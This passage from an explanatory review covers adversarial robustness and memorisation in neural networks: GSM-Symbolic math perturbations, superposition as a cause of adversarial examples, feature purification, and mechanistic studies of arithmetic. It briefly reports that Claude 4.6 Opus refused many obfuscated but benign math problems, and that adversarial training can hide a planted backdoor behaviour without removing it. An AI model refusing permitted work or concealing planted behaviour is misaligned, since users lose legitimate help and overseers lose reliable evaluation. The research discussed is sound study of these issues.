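d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, x_syn and x_ant are versions of x with words replaced by synonyms and antonyms, and α and β are weights. The first part pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original.

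The balanced models missed far fewer antonyms than the others, but they were less resistant to synonyms than the SAFER models. They had also trained on the same kind of antonym edit that the test used, so the test doesn't show whether they would detect other changes of meaning. Some of the antonym attack's successes are not errors. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which still implies a wish for outdoor activities if "bad" replaces "great". Such cases should affect all the models about equally, so the differences between models are more reliable than the absolute figures.

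### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

Language models can now solve tasks that require several steps of reasoning, and researchers use altered mathematics problems to find out how. GSM8K is a popular set of school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because the problems are public, a model may have seen some of them in training and memorized the answers.

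In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates. Each template specifies which names and numbers can change, what values they can take and how to compute the answer. They generated 50 variants from each template. Changing the names doesn't affect the correct answer, and changing the numbers usually changes the answer but not the method. A model that had learned the method should do about equally well on the originals and the variants.

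Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions with one or two additional conditions, such as a discount on a large phone bill, and a version called GSM-NoOp, in which they added a clause that sounds relevant but makes no difference. The table shows the accuracy of five models:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
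|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The additional conditions make a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score isn't necessarily a failure of robustness. The irrelevant clause is a better test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

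The more capable o1-preview made similar mistakes. When a problem gave current prices for school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, it calculated last year's total instead of the current one. Several models did no better on GSM-NoOp after seeing eight solved variants of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, though some weaker models improved a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. A model that has learned to subtract whenever a problem mentions a smaller group would make the kiwi mistake. But they use this hypothesis to explain both the small drop in accuracy on problems with new names and numbers and the large drop on problems with irrelevant clauses, and the evidence for the two drops is not equally good.

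### How much of the drop is real

With only 100 original problems, chance could often move a score of 87% by three points or more. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider most of the drops on the variants statistically significant, but acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of some critics, who also treat the 100 problems as a sample.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the models. Their statistical model lets each template have its own difficulty, because a problem and its variants are not independent. The drop was significant for only 8 of the 20. A drop that is not significant may still be real, but the data give little support for a claim about all language models.

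They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits in a problem. A problem with the numbers 4 and 8 scores about 1.5, and one with 44 and 58 scores about 3.4. After adjusting for this measure, they found that the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

A model that fails on larger numbers has not learned the true rule for these problems, since the rule also covers large numbers. But it may be failing because it makes arithmetic errors, not because it copies a remembered solution. For one small model, phi-2, the drop in accuracy disappeared when Długosz and colleagues had it write a short program to do the calculation. Two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, showed a drop only with the original style of worked examples, and the size of the numbers did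 not explain it. Długosz and colleagues think these two were probably repeating patterns from their training data.

Their study did not test irrelevant clauses, which lowered accuracy by about 15 points for o1-preview and over 60 for Phi-3-mini. Those drops are far too large for the same statistical objection to apply. A different objection is that some of the problems may be ambiguous. People expect a question to contain only useful information, so they can mistake an odd clause for an instruction. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a person might reasonably leave out the donated items. The kiwi problem is much clearer. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which compares ways of solving GSM-Symbolic problems, recommends giving people the problems that every method failed to solve, to separate ambiguous questions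 from real failures. Jia and Liang's results for people served the same purpose.

### How newer models do

By 2026, alterations of this kind affected stronger models much less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven types of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic uses. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had its performance collapse when the problems contained distracting context. Most changes to format and wording also had little effect on the stronger models.

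Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used much harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They altered the text in 13 ways that make it difficult to read but leave the problem and its answer unchanged. Some changes reversed the word order or laid the problem out in a zigzag on a grid. Others mixed two problems together, word by word or letter by letter. Where the model needed a rule to decode the text, the prompt supplied it.

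Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, but mostly because Claude refused to answer, so the drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. Models with openly available weights did much worse, with average drops of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Even Gemini scored only 65% on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down a grid, compared with 99% when it ran back and forth across the grid.

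A model could fail these tests even if it has learned the mathematical rule, because it has to decode the text before it can solve the problem, and because Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it exceeded a length limit. They therefore also gave the models several unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last. The open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone, so the amount of earlier text can hurt their reasoning.

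The good scores are ambiguous too. The competition problems and their answers were already public, and the alterations don't change the answers, so a model that decoded enough of the text to recognise a problem could give a remembered answer. GSM-Symbolic at least rules that out, because it changes the numbers in its problems.

Some recent evidence is less favourable. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models which write out their reasoning, and agents built on them, remain highly fragile when their input contains distracting material. This test is closer to GSM-NoOp than the mixed problems of Golikov and colleagues are, because Golikov and colleagues' prompts told the models which problem to ignore.

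The early findings about shortcuts still hold for the models tested. The broader conclusion from GSM-Symbolic, that language models cannot reason logically, looks much weaker. The best models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy when names and numbers were changed, and newer tests show that strong models can handle many changes that a fixed template could not. Irrelevant material remains a more serious problem, and improvement there seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of distraction.

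### Learning the rule or practising the test

A model may improve on altered problems because it has learned more of the rule, or because its training included similar alterations. If it trained on similar alterations, passing the test is weaker evidence that it has learned the true rule, as with adversarial training on images. GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, so *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* recommends testing models on new, unpublished variants.

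Several of the earlier studies show that training on altered text can have narrow benefits. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training set, the models relied less on the shortcuts. The models may have learned to use word order, or they may have learned only to handle the templates. Niven and Kao found that training on negated arguments raised BERT's score above chance, but they traced the gain to new cues linking the wording of claims and assumptions.

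Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one additional condition. It became slightly better at new problems of that kind and worse at problems with two additional conditions. A model that had learned how to handle conditions in general should have improved on both. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training can hide a planted behaviour without removing it.

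*Lost in the Noise* describes a more promising kind of training, which rewards a model for its reasoning as well as its final answer. This improved robustness to distracting material. Rewarding the reasoning should make it harder for a model to succeed with a shortcut. The gain would be better evidence of that if it carried over to kinds of distraction absent from training.

Another approach is to change a problem so that the familiar method stops working. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) calls this a hard perturbation, in contrast to the simple perturbations in GSM-Symbolic, which keep the solution steps the same. For example, a student can solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by finding two whole numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6. The same method works for x² − 7x + 12 = 0 but fails for x² − 7x + 11 = 0, which has no whole-number solutions. A model that has memorised the method will try to use it anyway.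 However, the new problem may also require more skill, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model relied on memory or that the problem was too hard for it.

Experts can also look for weaknesses by editing a problem without changing its answer. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes expert edits that exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. On one competition problem, such edits reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 70% to 20%. This is one example of a large drop, not an average, but a model is less likely to have been trained on edits that an expert designed for a particular problem. Price and colleagues found the failures on long carries in a similar way.

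## What the inside of robust and brittle networks shows

A robustness test can show that a network fails, but not why. The network may rely on the wrong patterns, as BERT did when it picked the assumption with "not" in it, or it may have learned the right patterns but stored them in a way that lets them interfere with one another. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at the network's weights and its activations, the values its units take for a given input.

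### Right features that interfere

A layer with 50 units can represent 50 features as perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. It can represent many more if the directions overlap slightly, which is superposition. This usually works because most features are absent from most inputs. The cost is interference. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength in the current input, the network reads feature j as

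aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap and is zero when the directions are perpendicular.

Suppose the 50 units hold 101 features, one of which is "cat". If the feature directions are spread evenly, each of the other 100 overlaps with "cat" by about 0.1, some positively and some negatively. The network outputs "cat" when the measured strength of that feature exceeds 0.5. An ordinary picture without a cat contains, say, four of the other features at strength 1. Together they add at most about 0.4 to the measured strength of "cat", so the network correctly does not output "cat".

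Suppose an attacker takes a picture in which the interference cancels out and changes each of the 100 other features by 0.06, raising those whose overlap with "cat" is positive and lowering those whose overlap is negative. Each change adds only 0.006 to the "cat" reading, but together they add 0.6, and the network classifies the picture as a cat. If "cat" had been perpendicular to the other features, its reading would have stayed at zero.

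This network has learned a good feature for cats, but it still departs from the true rule by detecting a cat where there is none. The error comes from compression, not from learning the wrong feature.

### Toy networks whose features are known

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on networks small enough for the researchers to know every feature. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Their networks are trained to compress a list of 100 feature values into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct it. The true rule is to return the input, so the correct output is known exactly for every input.

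Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. A network gains a lot from letting features overlap when each feature is usually absent, but little when every feature is present in every input. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time, and attacked them with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

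Gorton and Lewis then ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training to make networks more robust. These networks had less superposition than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined in detail, features in the ordinary network interfered with one another about twice as much on average as features in the robust one. The robust networks were often even more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that how the features overlap matters, as well as how much they overlap in total.

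The 2022 evidence was a correlation, and a network that represents more features may give an attacker more to exploit. The reverse experiment helps answer these objections because it changes superposition without changing the original data. But adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and reduce superposition as a side effect.

Another objection is that the measure, which adds up the squared weights and divides by the number of units, depends on the scale of the weights. In many networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant would change the measure without changing any classification. The 2022 networks don't have this problem because they use the same weights to compress and restore the features, so rescaling would spoil the output. A second measure that doesn't depend on scale broadly agreed with the first.

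A third objection comes from a 2022 finding by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks are less brittle than shallow, wide ones. One might expect the reverse, because a narrow layer has to hold more information per unit than a wide one. But if both kinds of network have the same total number of units and learn the same features, it is unclear which should have more superposition, so the finding is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

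### Predicting the attack from the weights

If interference causes the failures, it should be possible to predict from the weights which attacks will work. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their task, the input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

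For example, a network might represent four classes as the directions north, east, south and west on a plane, so that evidence for south cancels evidence for north. Given evidence of 0.6 for north and 0.5 for east, it correctly answers north. Adding 0.11 for south lowers north's score to 0.49, and the answer becomes east, although north still has the most evidence.

In a network of this kind, the most effective change δ of a given L2 length, for moving an input from class s to class t, satisfies

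δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the changes that projected gradient descent found, using a similarity score of 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial examples at any attack strength they tried. An independent replication has since confirmed the main results for these toy networks.

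The arrangement of the features also determined whether an attack on one network would fool another. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, each network arranged the classes in its own way, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed transfer to predictive patterns that different networks share. In the toy task, transfer also required the networks to have similar ways of storing what they had learned.

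Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network brittle, but that a network can also become brittle without it. Nakkiran's network for black and white pictures, for instance, became brittle by memorising wrong labels.

### Superposition in image classifiers

Interference is much harder to measure in a real image classifier because nobody has a list of its features. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the final layer, which has a known direction for each class. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final one. For each successful attack, they used the final layer's weights to predict the attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target, then compared the prediction with the effect of the pixel changes.

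On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between prediction and effect was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. However, the 2-dimensional network was much less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. In a network without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, and reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

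Attacks also succeeded at the low end of this range, where overlap between the class directions does little to explain the attacks. Features may still interfere with each other in earlier layers, which this method does not measure.

To study earlier layers, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet against L2 changes of up to 0, 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

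Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since densely packed features are harder to separate. They could not think of another explanation, but adversarial training may provide one. It makes a network ignore many faint patterns, which could make its activations simpler and easier to rebuild. Superposition would then fall as a result of the greater robustness, without having caused the original brittleness. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18 and see whether robustness followed.

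They also found that pictures altered by an attack activate more features than ordinary pictures do. In the last stage of the network, the autoencoder used about 126 features for an ordinary picture and 351 for one altered by projected gradient descent. The interference theory predicts this increase, but the autoencoder may need more features simply because the altered picture is unusual.

Another study contradicts the simplest version of the theory. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features by their share p of the total activation in an autoencoder:

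effective features = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while three with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter count as about 2.8. Dividing this count by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can reduce or increase superposition, depending on the task and the size of the network. If superposition were the main cause of brittleness, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. The number of features fell in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. It rose in large networks and on easier tasks, up to doubling on tasks with two classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers ended up with as many as four times more.

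The two ResNet results could both be right. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make it a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so a network of the same size has less room to add features. The measures also differ, and both depend on how well the autoencoder works. But if a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, the total amount of superposition cannot determine how brittle it is.

### Impurities in otherwise good features

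A network can store small errors in its features even if none of those features overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Feature Purification*. In their model, each input combines a few patterns from a large collection, plus some noise, and the label depends on which patterns are present and with what sign. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, so the data do not force the network's features to overlap.

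During ordinary training, each neuron learns mostly useful patterns, but every step of gradient descent also adds a little of whatever correlates with the label across the data. These additions build up into a faint trace of nearly all the patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. An input that contains 25 of 10,000 patterns barely activates the mixture. But an attacker can shift all 10,000 patterns slightly in the direction of the mixture, and the small effects add up as they do in superposition.

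Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in this setting, ordinary training produces a network that is almost always right on new inputs but almost never robust, even with unlimited examples. Adversarial training makes the network robust through a process they call feature purification, which removes the mixtures without adding new robust features or discarding the old ones.

Experiments on deeper networks are consistent with this account. Allen-Zhu and Li started with a ResNet-34 that was over 80% accurate on CIFAR-10 but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training raised its robust accuracy to over 42% and lowered its ordinary accuracy, which stayed above 65%. Most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. But the proof covers only two-layer networks, and a small change in a deep network's weights can greatly change what it computes.

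If purification is the main effect of adversarial training, a robust accuracy of 0% makes a network look further from the true rule than it is, because the network may already have learned most of what it needs. The brittle patterns would still be meaningful, since the mixtures come from real correlations with the label. This fits the finding that a network can learn to classify photographs from non-robust features alone.

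Purification and reduced superposition would also help explain why robust networks are easier for people to interpret. A neuron that responds to one clean pattern is easier to describe than one that also responds faintly to thousands of others. Bereska and colleagues cite several methods, such as smoothing a network's gradients, that were designed to make networks easier to interpret but also made them more robust. Their own results complicate the explanation, however, since some networks became more robust while representing more features.

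### The same answers by different procedures

Even perfect answers reveal little about a network's algorithm. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. With 53 numbers there are only 2,809 pairs, so a researcher can check them all, and a robustness test would add nothing. A network that gets every pair right computes the true rule on the whole domain, but it could do so with a memorised table or a general method.

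Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a small transformer had learned on this task. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and combines the two positions by trigonometry to get the angle of their sum. To add a and b modulo p, it gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / p )

for a few whole numbers k. Each term is largest when c is the correct answer.

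Zhong and colleagues found in the same year that some networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure. It also starts with positions on a circle but takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2. Every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can find the sum from the midpoint's line. This fails for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock and lies on every such line. The networks make up for these cases by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

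The procedure a network learned depended on details such as its design and random starting weights, and no one could identify it from the network's answers.

Inspecting a network can also show when it moves from memorising to something more general. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 53 and found that its number of effective features fell sharply just as it began to generalise. They interpret this as a change from a lookup table to a compact representation of the rule, though the drop alone would not show which procedure replaced the table.

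Large language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that models such as Llama3-8B rely on many neurons that each apply a simple heuristic. A neuron might, for instance, respond when a number falls in a certain range and favour answers that fit. For 47 + 38, if one neuron favours answers in the eighties and another favours answers ending in 5, only 85 fits both. A large enough collection of such heuristics can be right on nearly every ordinary sum without containing any general method of addition.

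This finding also suggests where to look for failures. A model that adds by carrying should do about equally well on all sums of the same length and number of carries, while a model that combines heuristics should do worse on sums where few of them apply. A researcher who knows what the neurons respond to can choose such sums. Someone changing digits without this knowledge might never find them.

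Superposition is a less likely explanation for failures on tasks like these. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, and tried to force superposition by reducing the number of dimensions available. Performance collapsed below about 12 dimensions for reversal and 10 for sorting. The researchers think this is because such tasks need nearly all their features on every input, so overlapping features would constantly interfere. If the same holds for the addition networks that failed on long carries, they failed because they had learned an incomplete procedure, not because of interference.

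### Whether robustness comes later

If a network finds a more general rule after it has become accurate, its robustness might also improve late. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues reported what they call delayed robustness in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a small part of ImageNet. With very long ordinary training, the networks became more resistant to adversarial examples long after their accuracy on new pictures had levelled off.

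One explanation for why robustness can increase late in training is based on the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into many regions and computes a linear function within each. Late in training, the borders between regions move away from the training examples and gather near the boundary between classes. The network's output then varies more smoothly around the examples, so small changes to those examples affect it less.

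A smoother function near the training data is not necessarily closer to the true rule, as with Głuch and Urbanke's method of dividing the input space into cells. Long training can also cause gradient masking by making a network so confident that the gradient of its loss almost vanishes. A late rise in robust accuracy is therefore convincing only if it holds up against attacks that don't depend on that gradient.

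Longer training does not always make a network robust. In the setting that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed, robust accuracy stays near zero throughout the very long period of ordinary training that their theorem covers. In the networks that Humayun and colleagues studied, robustness did arrive, but later than accuracy. Those networks already classified new pictures well while small changes could still easily fool them, so they had reached that accuracy without whatever later made them robust.

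### What inspection adds and where it misleads

Inspecting a network's internals can reveal errors too rare for any practical test to find, as it did with the quadratic network trained on the two spheres. It can also support claims about untested inputs, as in Papazov and colleagues' proofs about addition.

Most networks are too complicated for this, and the tools for studying them can mislead. Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, point out that two networks can pass this check and still respond differently to small changes in the input. For example, Petersen and Zech's brittle classifier relies heavily on a coordinate that is always zero in the data. An otherwise identical classifier that ignored this coordinate would have the same activations on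 all the data and would respond differently only if the coordinate changed.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani therefore measure how strongly a network's representation f responds to small changes, averaged over many inputs:

G = E [ J(x)ᵀ J(x) ]

If f(x) is a network's representation of the input x, J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. For a small change δ to the input, the average squared change in the representation is approximately δᵀGδ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). This measure was used to construct smooth distortions that affect one group of networks more than another. On CIFAR-10, the distortions clearly separated ordinary ResNet-18s from networks trained with each of three adversarial methods, on pictures and networks not used to construct them. They hardly separated two of the adversarial methods from each other. The method shows that robust and ordinary networks are sensitive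 to different changes in the input, but not which networks are closer to the true rule.

Bereska and colleagues warn that the features sparse autoencoders find depend on training settings, and that some may be artefacts that play no part in the network's computation. If the penalty on active features is too weak, a larger autoencoder keeps splitting one feature into several, so the number of features has no natural limit. They recommend using their measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

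A correct description of a network's main mechanism can also be incomplete. For example, the grammar that Weiss and colleagues extracted from one network didn't account for the few strings the network still misclassified. Attacks help find such gaps because they search for inputs on which the network and its description disagree.

### Attacks as a test of a proposed algorithm

Researchers have used adversarial attacks to study how transformers learn from examples in their input. In one standard task, the input contains pairs of numbers (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule, and the transformer has to predict y for a new x. Transformers do this well, and some researchers have proposed that they internally carry out a textbook method, such as least squares or a step of gradient descent. These methods can give nearly the same predictions on ordinary examples but may give different ones on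 altered examples.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new x is 3. For a rule of the form y = wx, two textbook methods estimate w as

least squares: w = Σxy / Σx²

one step of gradient descent from zero: w = 0.2 · Σxy

where 0.2 is the size of the step. Both give w = 2 and predict 6. If an attacker changes the first example to (3, 2), least squares predicts about 3.2 and gradient descent predicts 8.4. The same change pushes the two predictions in opposite directions, so a transformer's response to it would be evidence about which method, if either, it uses.

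This test differs from an ordinary robustness test because the textbook methods are not robust either. A transformer that carried out least squares should be misled by the same inputs that mislead least squares. Anwar and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks transferred poorly between transformers and both textbook methods, which they take as a sign that the transformers use a different algorithm. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger transformers trained in the same way from different random starting weights, which might mean that even these learn different algorithms.

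Poor transfer is much stronger evidence against the proposed algorithm when the attack was designed for least squares than when it was designed for the transformer. A good approximation of least squares should follow it, so an attack that changes the least-squares prediction should also change the transformer's. If the transformer carries out least squares with small errors, though, an attack on the transformer can exploit those errors, and it would then have little effect on exact least squares.

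Poor transfer of attacks between two transformers is weaker evidence that they use different algorithms. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, networks of the same design all learned to pick the class with the most evidence, yet 95% of attacks failed to transfer between networks that had arranged the classes differently. Two transformers could likewise use the same algorithm but fail on different inputs because they store its intermediate results differently.
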